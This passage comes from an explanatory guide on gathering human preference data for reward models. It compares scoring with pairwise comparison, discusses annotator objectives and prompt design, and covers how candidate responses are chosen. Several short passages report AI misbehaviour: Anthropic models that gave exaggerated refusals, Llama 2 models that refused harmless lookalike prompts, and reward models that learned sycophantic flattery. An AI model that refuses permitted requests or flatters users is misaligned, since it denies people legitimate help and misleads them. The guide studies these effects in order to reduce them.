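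Students who compared translations agreed with themselves more often in every row. The gap on the full data could be chance (p = 0.16), but it is consistent with the idea that seeing two translations gives people more information to judge by. But the students who compared did not agree more with one another. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that pairs give people more to disagree about, particularly when both translations are flawed in similar ways. Students with steady but different priorities would agree with themselves and not with one another, so self-agreement is a poor guide to whether annotators will give a reward model a single clear signal.

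The students also said how hard they had found the work, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Comparing averaged 5.69 and scoring 4.8. Scorers struggled to weigh different kinds of error, and with long sentences that contained only a few serious mistakes, while comparers struggled with pairs that were similar or similarly bad. (These difficulty ratings are themselves scores, given by two different groups of people, so they have all the usual problems.)

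Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models on the judgements, using regression for the standardised scores and the Bradley–Terry loss for the pairs. They tested each reward model by correlating its rewards with the number of edits each translation needed to match a human one. The correlation should be negative, because better translations need fewer edits. They also used the reward models to train a translation system and evaluated its output with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one.

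| Source of the judgements | Correlation with edits, scores | Correlation with edits, pairs | BLEU, scores | BLEU, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | −0.219 | −0.131 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Simulated from human translations | −0.257 | −0.131 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

The untrained system's BLEU was 27.0, so both formats helped, and scores helped more. The simulated judgements in the second row came from an automatic comparison with human translations and contained no annotator error, yet scores led by about as much. Human reliability therefore can't be the main reason for the lead. More likely, a score for each of 800 translations gave these small networks more information than 400 choices did. Modern reward models start from large language models that have already learned a lot about text, so the advantage may not carry over.

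The study also shows that scores can work when careful people give them. In an earlier project in the same line of research, researchers tried to improve a shopping site's translations using 148,000 user ratings on a five-star scale. They failed, and suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

### The same chat responses, scored and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested both formats on chat responses in *Peering Through Preferences*. Some people scored answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early language model, on a scale of 1 to 7, while others compared them in pairs. The researchers told both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement. They then converted the scores into choices and checked these against the comparisons for 500 pairs.

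| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

The two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs, but less than a quarter of those disagreements were outright reversals. Most involved a tie in one format. Scoring produced more ties (40.8% of pairs) than comparing (30.9%), which fits the tendency of scores to bunch near the top of the scale. When people expressed a preference in both formats, the preferences agreed about two thirds of the time. Still, the overall match of 41% is low, since answers picked at random in the same proportions would match on 33% of pairs.

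Because different people did the two tasks, these figures include ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement for comparisons by checking one annotator's choices against the majority of three others. They gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so a score-based choice matched a comparison about as well as one person's comparison matched other people's. The two figures aren't strictly equivalent, and the half points raise both (random answers would get about 55%). Still, they suggest that most of the apparent conflict between formats could be disagreement that two groups of people would have had even if they had used the same format.

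However, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers also used as an annotator, gave matching answers in the two formats for only 42% of 42,000 pairs. Differences between people can't explain that. But the researchers recorded a tie whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the responses, which produced many ties. A language model from 2023 also isn't good evidence about how people judge.

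Annotators' explanations suggest that the format can change what people pay attention to. In one case, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring them marked the dense response down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with scorers rewarding density and comparers choosing accuracy, so these examples don't support a general rule. The pairs for which scoring and comparing gave different results also tended to be closer in quality, where a small change in priorities is enough to change which response is preferred.

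Bansal and colleagues next tested whether the format affects the finished model. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human judgements. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses and each reward model selected the one it rated highest. People then compared these selections with answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much higher the selections' win rate was than that of an unselected Alpaca response.

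| How people judged the responses | Gain from training on scores | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By scoring | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Each way of judging favoured the reward model trained on the same format, but not equally. People who compared responses strongly preferred the picks of the comparison-trained model, while people who scored them barely distinguished between the two models, and a difference of 0.7 points on 553 instructions is well within chance. The comparison-trained model also learned from more judgements (46,500 against 24,600). The researchers still saw the effect after converting the scores into rankings before training, which suggests that the loss function isn't the whole cause. Testing reward models only by comparison may therefore favour those trained on comparison data.

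NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset allows a cleaner test of how useful each format is for training. Its responses already had human scores, and Wang and colleagues added comparisons of the same responses to train reward models both ways on matched data. Neither method was clearly better, and their best reward model combined the two. They tested the models on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so the evaluation again relied on comparisons. The results suggest that careful scores can be about as useful as comparisons for training, but they don't show which format people use more consistently. The painting study did test consistency, but not for chat responses.

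### Deciding with a pilot

With results this mixed, a developer is better off testing both formats on their own task. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a small sample in each format on items with known answers, estimating the noise, and choosing comparisons if theirs is low enough. Chat responses rarely have known answers and Theorem 1 can't supply the threshold, so the procedure needs some additions:

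1. **Choose realistic pairs.** Take a few hundred prompts like those the product will receive, with two candidates each from the current policy. For some prompts, create a known answer by copying a good response and planting a factual error in the copy. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so these pairs shouldn't be the whole pilot.
2. **Have every annotator use both formats.** Half should start by scoring and half by comparing, with a few days in between. This separates the effect of the format from differences between people and from familiarity with the responses.
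3. **Collect overlapping judgements.** Give each pair to at least three annotators, and show some pairs again later without telling them.
4. **Standardise the scores and convert them into choices in two ways.** First use two scores from the same annotator, then two scores from different annotators. If the full dataset will have one annotator per response, the second result is the relevant one. A plain average may also undersell the scores, as the results of Kagrecha and colleagues on five-point answers suggest.
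5. **Compare the formats on the same measures.** These are the error rate on known answers, agreement between annotators, self-agreement and time. Calculate alpha from choices in both cases, so that disagreement means the same thing.
6. **Train a small reward model on each format, using equal annotator hours.** Test both models on new responses that people have compared and on new responses that people have scored.

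The faster method can be the less accurate one. A rough way to combine speed and accuracy is to multiply the number of answers collected per hour by (2p − 1)², where p is the share of answers that are right. The second factor is 0 for coin tossing and 1 for perfect answers. Suppose comparing two responses takes a minute and is right 80% of the time, while scoring both takes 40 seconds and gives the right order 76% of the time. An hour of comparing gives 60 × 0.36 = 21.6, and an hour of scoring gives 90 × 0.27 = 24.3, so scoring comes out slightly ahead even though it produces more mistakes. By the same formula, one comparison counts as much as 68 pairs of scores on the distance task, but only 1.3 on the age task.

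A small pilot will detect only large differences in accuracy. With 200 known-answer judgements in each format and accuracies of around 80% and 75%, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, and wider if a few annotators supply most of the judgements. Confirming a gap as small as the one for taglines would take about 4,000 judgements per format. If the pilot finds similar accuracies, the developer can reasonably choose the cheaper format, but they should collect at least some scores if they need to know when every candidate is bad.

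## Stating the objective and writing prompts for it

If a developer asks only which of two answers is better, the annotator has to decide what "better" means. Here is an invented example:

| | |
|---|---|
| Prompt | I have a heavy cold and a six-hour drive tonight. How do I stay awake? |
| Candidate 1 | Have a coffee before you leave and another halfway. Stop every two hours, keep the car cool and put on a podcast you'll want to follow. |
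| Candidate 2 | Please don't drive tonight. Illness and tiredness slow your reactions, and some cold medicines make it worse. Leave in the morning or ask someone else to drive. |

Candidate 1 answers the question but Candidate 2 is safer, so the right choice depends on the *objective*, the quality that the developer tells annotators to judge by. If the developer doesn't state one, annotators choose their own. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators judge by helpfulness and choose Candidate 1, while 30 judge by safety and choose Candidate 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model learns a gap of ln(70/30) = 0.85 in favour of Candidate 1. It would learn the same gap if all 100 had judged by helpfulness and split 70 to 30 because the choice was fairly close. Collecting more judgements only gives a more precise estimate of the share of annotators who favour each objective.

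OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each handled this differently.

### One judgement with a priority rule

For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators for a single overall ranking and told them which quality to prioritize. When they ranked responses to train the reward model, they were to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. But for the final evaluation of the finished system, Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

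The researchers did not put safety first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and it might then have started refusing innocent ones. Different applications also carry different risks, so they thought developers should probably be able to adjust what a model refuses. They left that problem for later work.

Their instructions for the final evaluation are a good example of a usable priority rule. They illustrate each quality with specific behaviour, such as answering the question a user meant to ask, or correcting a false premise instead of hedging about it. Annotators should usually rank the more truthful and harmless output higher. They should prefer the more helpful output only if all of these conditions hold:

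1. It is much more helpful.
2. It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task isn't in a high-stakes area such as medical advice, legal advice, therapy or loan applications.

Candidate 1 is much more helpful to someone who is going to drive anyway. But a tired driver can kill people, so the other two conditions probably fail and Candidate 2 should win. Careful annotators could still disagree, since driving isn't on OpenAI's list of high-stakes areas and advice to stop every two hours reduces the risk. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested asking which output you would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

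The wording of the question also matters. Early in the project, OpenAI asked annotators whether each output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because they had to speculate about how someone would use the text. It then asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. OpenAI revised its instructions throughout the project, so judgements from different months may reflect different rules. Storing the instruction version with each judgement would make such changes easy to trace.

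A single ranking is simple to collect, but it builds the developer's priorities into the data. If annotators put helpfulness first, the developer can't later recover a safety-first ranking from their choices.

### Separate collections for helpfulness and safety

Meta collected judgements of helpfulness and safety separately for its Llama 2 chat models. As Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2*, an answer can be helpful because it gives dangerous instructions, and separate collections allowed Meta to write specific guidelines for each quality. In the safety collection, annotators wrote prompts intended to elicit unsafe answers and then picked the safer of two responses. Meta also collected a label for whether each response was actually safe:

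| Chosen response | Other response | Share of the safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |

In 35% of pairs, even the chosen response was unsafe, which the comparison alone wouldn't have revealed. Meta left out pairs where annotators chose an unsafe response over a safe one, on the grounds that people should prefer the safer response. The percentages therefore don't show how often annotators made that choice, whether by mistake or because the safe answer was useless.

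Meta then trained two reward models. The table shows how often each predicted the annotators' choices:

| Reward model | Helpfulness test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Each of Meta's reward models did better than the other on its own objective, but the helpfulness model was less than two points behind on safety. Half its training data came from Meta's safety collection and public datasets, so it wasn't trained only on helpfulness. Touvron and colleagues suggest that a single reward model would struggle because it would also have to learn which prompts are adversarial. This seems plausible, but the results don't include a model trained equally on both objectives, so we can't tell from them how much Meta gained by using two models.

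Collecting separately has a clearer advantage, which is that the developer can set priorities later. Suppose a helpfulness model puts Candidate 1 ahead by 1.2 and a safety model puts Candidate 2 ahead by 1.5. If the developer gives helpfulness a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, Candidate 1 leads by

1.2w − 1.5(1 − w)

which is positive when w is above 0.56. The developer can change w without collecting any new judgements. Separate data also has other uses. Anthropic, for example, trained a purely helpful model on its helpfulness comparisons alone, and *Constitutional AI* (2022) uses such models as the starting point for a different way of making assistants harmless.

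Someone still has to choose w, and the annotators may have given little evidence about it. If the safety collection contains only adversarial prompts and the helpfulness collection only ordinary ones, nobody judges the safety of answers to ordinary questions, such as one about driving with a cold. One remedy is to have annotators answer both questions about the same pair. PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the datasets that *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) analyses, records which response is more helpful and, separately, which is safer. This takes more work per pair, but it shows the developer where the two objectives conflict.

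### Choosing the worse answer on purpose

Anthropic also collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, but reversed the question for harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators chatted with a model and chose between two responses at every turn. For helpfulness, they picked the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (*red teaming*) and picked the more harmful response. The conversation continued from the response they picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve and red-teaming conversations tended to get worse.

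This was a good way to discover how badly the model could behave. But after the first turn, the data contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request. A reward model could learn from it that refusing is better than complying, but not that a thoughtful reply is better than a flat refusal. Many of the policies Anthropic trained at this stage gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers had hoped the model would act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it.

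They partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning stage, and they recommend that other developers ask annotators to pick the better response in both collections. But in early trials, annotators who had to provoke harmful responses and also pick the least harmful one got confused and made mistakes. Meta gave its annotators the same two tasks. It may be simpler for one person to write the adversarial prompts and another to judge the responses.

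The experiment also shows that the objectives can conflict strongly. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. This makes sense because the response to a harmful request that looks most helpful is often the one that complies. Still, separately collected datasets don't always require separate reward models. Models trained on both datasets learned to favour help in ordinary conversations and refusals in harmful ones, and larger models were less affected by the proportions of the two.

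### How much to leave to the annotator

Anthropic mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues were testing training methods and didn't want to prescribe definitions. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

They did give annotators one firm rule, that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Annotators often preferred responses with broken web links, even though these are among the easiest falsehoods to catch. A criterion has little effect if annotators lack the time or incentive to check whether responses meet it.

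Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs, a rate Bai and colleagues call poor. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another more often, at 72.6%, but this doesn't show that detailed instructions improve agreement, because OpenAI had selected those annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers, and the two groups judged different prompts and responses.

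People can recognise a good answer without having a rule for it. This is the main argument for leaving annotators some discretion, and for using human judgements at all. If written rules could settle every pair, software could apply them instead of annotators.

Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who need discretion because legal principles conflict and nobody can anticipate every case. In their example, a user who feels tired and can't concentrate asks for health advice. Accuracy, referring the user to a doctor and reducing anxiety are all reasonable aims, but the best response depends on which takes priority. Adding principles doesn't solve this, because a larger set covers more pairs of responses but also produces conflicts on more of them. Narrower principles conflict less often but leave more pairs uncovered.

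The same researchers also provide evidence for stricter guidelines. They used PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, along with 21 principles from an earlier project, such as being helpful and avoiding racism and sexism. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged each pair separately on each principle. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured a response favoured the same one, or none favoured either. When the principles agreed on a response, human annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14–20% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

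I think Buyl and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call these choices arbitrary. The annotators weren't working from these 21 principles, and GPT-4o can misjudge a pair (the researchers acknowledge this second problem). Two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, went against the same consensus in 9.3% and 15.6% of cases in Anthropic's data. Between a third and a half of the annotators' rate could therefore be disagreement with GPT-4o that any other judge would show. Some of the rest could be mistakes caused by the confusing red-teaming task.

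The complaint that datasets rarely record the reason for a choice is harder to dismiss. Without it, nobody can tell whether an annotator made a mistake, applied different priorities or noticed something the principles missed. A reasonable compromise is to write firm rules for factual errors and for conflicts between objectives, and leave matters such as tone to the annotator. Annotators could also tick a box to show when a rule decided their choice.

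Developers can also use detailed guidelines to test applicants. One of Meta's tests had 42 questions, including some on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, and applicants had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of them. Testing should make the judgements more consistent, but it also selects people who already share the company's views.

### What annotators write

Annotators can apply an objective only to the situations that the prompts create. If no prompt brings helpfulness and safety into conflict, the annotators' choices won't show which should take priority. Developers therefore have to give instructions for writing prompts as well as for judging responses.

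Anthropic let annotators ask for help with any task that could be done in text, and sent suggestions to those whose work it trusted. They could paste in a long document and ask questions about it, or write something one paragraph at a time. They could request a very short or very thorough answer, then reward the response that complied. Anthropic also wanted tasks that sound bad but aren't, such as turning an angry email full of swearing into a friendly one, to distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness more precisely in the data.

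OpenAI asked its annotators for three kinds of prompt (the examples are invented):

| Kind | What the annotator wrote | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Any task, as long as the set stayed varied | Write a toast for a colleague who is retiring after 30 years. |
| Few-shot | An instruction with several worked examples | Give the opposite. Hot: cold. Early: late. Generous: |
| User-based | A task matching a use described by someone on the waiting list for OpenAI's models | Describe this wool blanket in two sentences for an online shop. |

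OpenAI needed annotators to write prompts because customers rarely gave instructions to the original GPT-3, which was designed to continue text. For the fine-tuning stage before the comparisons, it also made several prompts from a single few-shot instruction by choosing different worked examples, so the number of prompts overstates their variety.

A prompt can be a single request or the latest turn in a conversation. Anthropic's conversations typically produced about four comparisons, and Meta's data averaged 3.9 turns per dialogue. Conversations produce requests that people seldom write from scratch, such as "shorter, please" or "that's not what I meant". However, four comparisons from one conversation share an author, a topic and most of their text, so they contain less information than four comparisons from unrelated prompts. A careless choice also affects later turns, because the conversation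 continues from the chosen response. Anthropic's reward models were slightly more accurate on the first turn than on later ones, where their accuracy was nearly constant.

For the safety collection, Meta told annotators to vary both the topic of their adversarial prompts, such as crime, hateful behaviour or advice that should come from a qualified professional, and the style, such as role play, false premises or languages other than English. Putting topics and styles in a grid makes it easy to see which combinations nobody has tried. Adversarial prompts don't have to be dangerous. For example, Anthropic suggested asking why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, to see whether the model would correct the user.

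Safety datasets also need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Meta tested its models on 210 of these, including a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The models refused legitimate requests more often as Meta added safety data to their training. Even with all the safety data included, they refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but they refused a much larger share of the 210 harmless prompts. If annotators compared answers to such prompts, the reward model would have direct evidence that refusing them is wrong.

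Red teaming can also be unpleasant. Anthropic warned annotators that they might see upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

### Prompts from annotators and from users

Customers supplied about 80% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward model training set (26,584), and annotators supplied the other 6,623. The customers' prompts show what people want from a model. About 57% of their requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. Researchers had favoured those last two tasks in public datasets because they are easy to grade automatically.

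Ouyang and colleagues tested how much this mismatch matters by training versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of such public tasks. On customers' prompts, annotators preferred the outputs of a GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on its own demonstrations at least 70% of the time. But 89% of the prompts for those demonstrations came from annotators, not customers. Prompts by annotators can therefore prepare a model fairly well for real users, at least when the annotators have some idea of what users want. (The demonstrations may also have been better than the answers in the public datasets.)

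Prompts from users also have gaps. Over 96% of OpenAI's user prompts were in English, and they came from customers experimenting on a test page rather than from finished products. Ordinary use also produces few examples of rare but serious risks, so safety datasets still need prompts written specifically to cover them.

Real prompts are often shorter and less clear than invented ones. In the demonstration data, the median customer prompt was 67 tokens (words or parts of words), while the median annotator prompt was 324. Much of that difference probably comes from the worked examples in few-shot prompts, since the prompts Meta's annotators wrote averaged only 31 tokens. OpenAI labelled 7.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as ambiguous. It told annotators to infer what the user wanted and to skip very unclear requests. Skipping them avoids guesswork but also removes the cases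 where the best response is a clarifying question.

Privacy is the main argument against using prompts from users, because contractors will read them and a model may learn from them. OpenAI repeatedly told customers that it could use their data for training, and it filtered personal information out of the training prompts. It also accepted no more than 200 prompts from any one user and removed near-duplicates that began with the same long passage. It excluded users whose prompts were in the training data from the test data, so that the test would measure performance on new customers.

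Language models can write additional prompts. Anthropic showed a model about ten good human requests at a time and had it write more, which produced 369,000 prompts to add to 137,000 from its preference data. Reinforcement learning worked about equally well on both kinds. But annotators didn't compare responses to the generated prompts, so this result doesn't show whether those prompts would be equally useful for training a reward model.

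A sensible mix for most products would be mostly users' prompts, collected with permission, plus prompts that annotators write to cover whatever the users leave out.

### Should the author of a prompt judge the answers?

At Anthropic and Meta, the person who wrote a prompt also chose between the responses. At OpenAI, annotators mostly judged responses to prompts from customers they had never met. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator may misread what a customer wanted.

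Prompt authors don't have this problem, because someone who asks for "a short summary for my boss" knows how much the boss already understands. They also tend to write about subjects they know, which should help them notice errors.

But an author who asks why their favourite diet works may prefer the response that agrees with them, and a reward model trained on such choices will encourage flattery (known as *sycophancy*). An author who invents a request may also have no real need for the answer, and so know no better than anyone else what would satisfy the request.

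When annotators judge answers to their own prompts, topics also become tied to individuals. In an early phase at Anthropic, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. If one of them writes most of the cooking prompts and also judges the answers, the reward model can't separate good cooking advice from that person's taste. Bai and colleagues selected their regular annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, because they conjectured that people who write well also judge well. The annotators' low agreement with researchers gives this conjecture little support.

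A developer can measure the effect of authorship with a sample of a few hundred prompts. Each author writes a sentence about what they want before seeing the candidate responses, then judges the pair. Two other people judge the same pair without reading the sentence. Suppose these outsiders agree with each other on 74% of pairs, but each agrees with the author on only 66%. The developer then shows the authors' sentences to two new outsiders. If their agreement with the authors rises to around 74%, the original outsiders disagreed mostly because they lacked information, and the developer can include the sentence with every prompt. If it stays near 66%, the authors probably have some bias towards their own views, and other people should do the judging. For adversarial prompts, it seems best to use a separate judge from the start, given the mistakes Anthropic's annotators made.

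### From objective to finished prompt

Suppose a company wants a reward model for an assistant that helps people write difficult emails. "Choose the better email" would leave annotators to decide whether politeness matters more than getting results. A more useful objective would be:

*Choose the email that the user could send with the fewest changes. It should do what they asked and use only facts they provided. If one email is more persuasive but invents a fact or makes a threat the user didn't ask for, choose the other.*

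The second sentence defines quality and the third is a priority rule. Annotators can still use their own judgement about tone.

| | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Weak | Write a complaint email to my landlord. |
| Stronger | My boiler has been broken for nine days. I rang my landlord on Monday and Thursday, and both times he promised an engineer, but nobody has come. Write him an email of under 120 words asking for a repair date by Friday. I'm furious, but I need him to renew my lease in March. |

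The weak prompt provides no facts, so both candidates will probably invent a complaint or leave blanks for the user to fill in. The annotator will then have little to judge except style. With the stronger prompt, they can check the nine days, the two phone calls, the deadline and the length. The lease also creates a conflict, because an email that expresses the user's anger may damage a relationship they need. The author might state what they want as "I want a date in writing without starting a fight."

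The conversation can then continue to a case where the priorities matter more: "He says it will take another two weeks. Can I stop paying rent?" In some places the user could lose their home by acting on a confident yes, even though it might look like the more helpful answer. The guidelines should say that accuracy comes first on legal questions, and that annotators should look up the law or skip the pair if they can't tell which answer is right.

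The weak prompt still belongs in the dataset, because real users write prompts like it. Half of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward model training set were 64 tokens or shorter, and a quarter were 20 or shorter. But the guidelines need to define a good answer to a vague prompt. In its evaluation instructions, OpenAI told annotators that a model replying to a real email shouldn't invent an excuse such as "I can't make it this time", but that it can make up whatever context it needs for an email to Socrates. For the landlord email, the best response might be a draft with clearly marked blanks, or a question about what went wrong.

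## Producing candidates and choosing the best of them

Once the landlord prompt is ready, the developer needs at least two emails for an annotator to compare. If both ask for a repair date in nearly the same words, the choice will be nearly random. If one is gibberish, everyone will choose correctly, but the reward model will learn little about writing emails.

### Making candidates that differ

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt usually produces a different response each time. The simplest way to get several candidates is therefore to run the prompt several times.

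A setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how random the picks are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model is choosing the first word of the landlord email:

| First word | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dear | 81% | 70% | 59% |
| Hello | 14% | 20% | 25% |
| Hi | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Chance that two emails start with the same word | 68% | 54% | 43% |

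Higher temperatures make candidates more varied but also make mistakes, such as a wrong date, more likely. Ziegler and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 to improve the quality of their texts, although they needed four different texts for each prompt. For story continuation, they kept only continuations with a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens and cut them off at that full stop, so annotators could judge whole sentences of similar length.

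Another method is to take the two responses from different models. For Llama 2, Meta used different variants of its model and also varied the temperature. NVIDIA used two different models for each prompt in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Two models are more likely to differ in approach, for example when one drafts the email and the other asks what went wrong. But if one model is usually better, the reward model may learn to recognise that model's style instead of what makes an answer good. Varying which models are paired reduces this risk. Other models may also not make the same mistakes as the policy, so developers usually take many candidates from the policy itself and refresh them as it changes.

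Annotators can't choose a kind of answer that no candidate offers. If every draft of a letter to a landlord is polite, people who prefer a blunt one can't show it. Experiments in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) illustrate that reward models can't learn certain preferences from data collected in the usual way, and the researchers built a dataset called Community Alignment to represent a wider range of preferences.

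### How different the candidates should be

People are inconsistent about close pairs. Lambert was once asked to choose between two ChatGPT answers so similar in content that the choice would have been noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. When testing models, the researchers left out pairs in which people had called one response only "slightly better", because answers on those pairs were too inconsistent.

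Close pairs can still be informative. Wang and colleagues found that when annotators compared two responses with the same helpfulness score in NVIDIA's data, they consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

Very unequal pairs have a different problem. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) compares them to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. The researchers use a standard statistical measure called *Fisher information*, which says how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. Suppose the reward depends on one feature of an email, such as how specific it is, and the reward model has to learn how much weight (β) people give to that feature. If two emails differ by d on this feature, one comparison provides

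information about β = d² · p(1 − p), where p = σ(βd)

Here p is the chance that annotators choose the more specific email. If the true weight is 1, this gives:

| Difference d | Chance of choosing the more specific email | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

Comparing two equally specific emails provides no information about the weight on specificity, because the choice can't depend on how specific they are. If one email is far more specific than the other, the comparison provides little information because the choice is predictable. The most informative difference in this example is about 2.4, where 92% of people would choose the same email. The ideal difference is probably smaller for real responses, because they differ in many ways at once and a single choice doesn't show which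 differences mattered.

Two experiments seem to disagree about which pairs to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) sampled several responses to each prompt and used the model's predicted rewards to decide which pair to label. Choosing the pair with the smallest gap in predicted reward worked better than choosing at random, and choosing the pair with the largest gap worked worst. Sun and colleagues ranked ten responses per prompt with an existing reward model, which they also used in place of human annotators. Reward models trained on the two middle responses often failed to improve the selected answers, while those trained on the best and worst responses did well.

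The word "gap" means different things in these two experiments, which probably explains the conflict. When a model is still learning, a small gap between its predictions may only mean that it can't yet distinguish the responses, and an annotator can help it do so. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a small gap meant that the stand-in annotator rated the responses about equally good, so its labels were often wrong.

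Some selection methods try to separate these cases by estimating the reward model's uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes one called InfoMax, which picks the pair whose predicted outcome has the widest range of plausible values. Suppose the chance that A beats B lies between 45% and 55%, while the chance that C beats D lies between 20% and 80%. Both predictions centre on 50%, but InfoMax would choose C and D because the estimate for A and B is already precise. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), extends the idea to choosing the annotator as well as the pair, so that questions go to people with the relevant expertise. These methods need an existing reward model, so the first batch of pairs has to be random or nearly so.

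A developer who takes two random samples from one model should probably worry more about candidates that are too alike. Sun and colleagues found that random pairs from one model had about the same average gap in quality as pairs they had deliberately made similar. They also calculated how often annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model would choose the better response. In one example, doubling the spread in quality raised this rate from 67.5% to 77.8%, as did making the annotators twice as sensitive to differences.

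### Comparing answers to different prompts

In 2024 Sun and colleagues proposed widening the gap another way, by comparing answers to different prompts. An annotator might see the landlord prompt and a draft email beside a request for lentil soup and a recipe, then decide which response answers its prompt better. The Bradley–Terry formula allows this because the network calculates each reward separately.

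The proposal relies on models handling some prompts better than others. Suppose that rewards for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and that the average rewards of different prompts also have a standard deviation of 1. The gap between two answers then has a standard deviation of 1.41 if they share a prompt and 2 if they don't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would choose the better answer 72.5% of the time when the prompt is shared and 77.8% when it isn't. Sun and colleagues prove that mixing prompts never lowers average accuracy under fairly general assumptions, including that accuracy depends only on the gap in quality. Comparing answers to different prompts would also link prompts that are otherwise unconnected, so adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards would change the loss.

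Researchers tested training reward models on comparisons between responses to different prompts, using six language models and 40,000 comparisons per reward model. Each reward model then chose one of 500 responses to each new prompt. Those trained on comparisons across prompts chose better responses, especially when the answers to each prompt in the training data had been similar. When the same-prompt pairs consisted of the best and worst of ten answers, comparing across prompts helped less but did no obvious harm.

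One weakness is that an existing reward model made these judgements instead of people, with random errors that were more common when two rewards were close. A reward model can compare an email with a recipe as easily as it compares two emails, but a person has to decide how good each is of its kind, which is close to giving each a score. Someone who is strict about recipes and lenient about emails would make systematic errors that the simulation leaves out. Annotators would also have to read two prompts instead of one.

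The stand-in annotator is also questionable. If it learned only from comparisons within prompts, as most reward models do, its rewards for responses to different prompts could be offset from each other by arbitrary amounts. A developer interested in the method should first have people judge a few hundred pairs from the same prompt and a few hundred from different prompts, and check whether they agree as often on both.

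### Choosing between two or among several

Showing the annotator one pair of responses is the simplest method, and the usual pairwise loss applies directly. Meta chose pairs mainly to cover a greater variety of prompts. But the annotator has to read a whole prompt to make one choice, which is wasteful if the prompt is a long article.

Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed annotators four candidates at once and asked for the best, so that they had to read the prompt only once. This is a *best-of-K choice*, with K = 4. (Best-of-n sampling instead uses a reward model to choose.) The researchers had first tried scores from 1 to 10, but ran into the usual problems that annotators use the scale differently and their scoring drifts. Annotators could also pass the quality checks with simple strategies when most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8.

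To train on a best-of-K choice, the developer extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two candidates with a function called *softmax*:

P(candidate *i* is chosen) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_K))

loss = −log P(the candidate that the annotator chose)

With two candidates, this is the same as the pairwise loss. Suppose the reward model gives four emails rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11.

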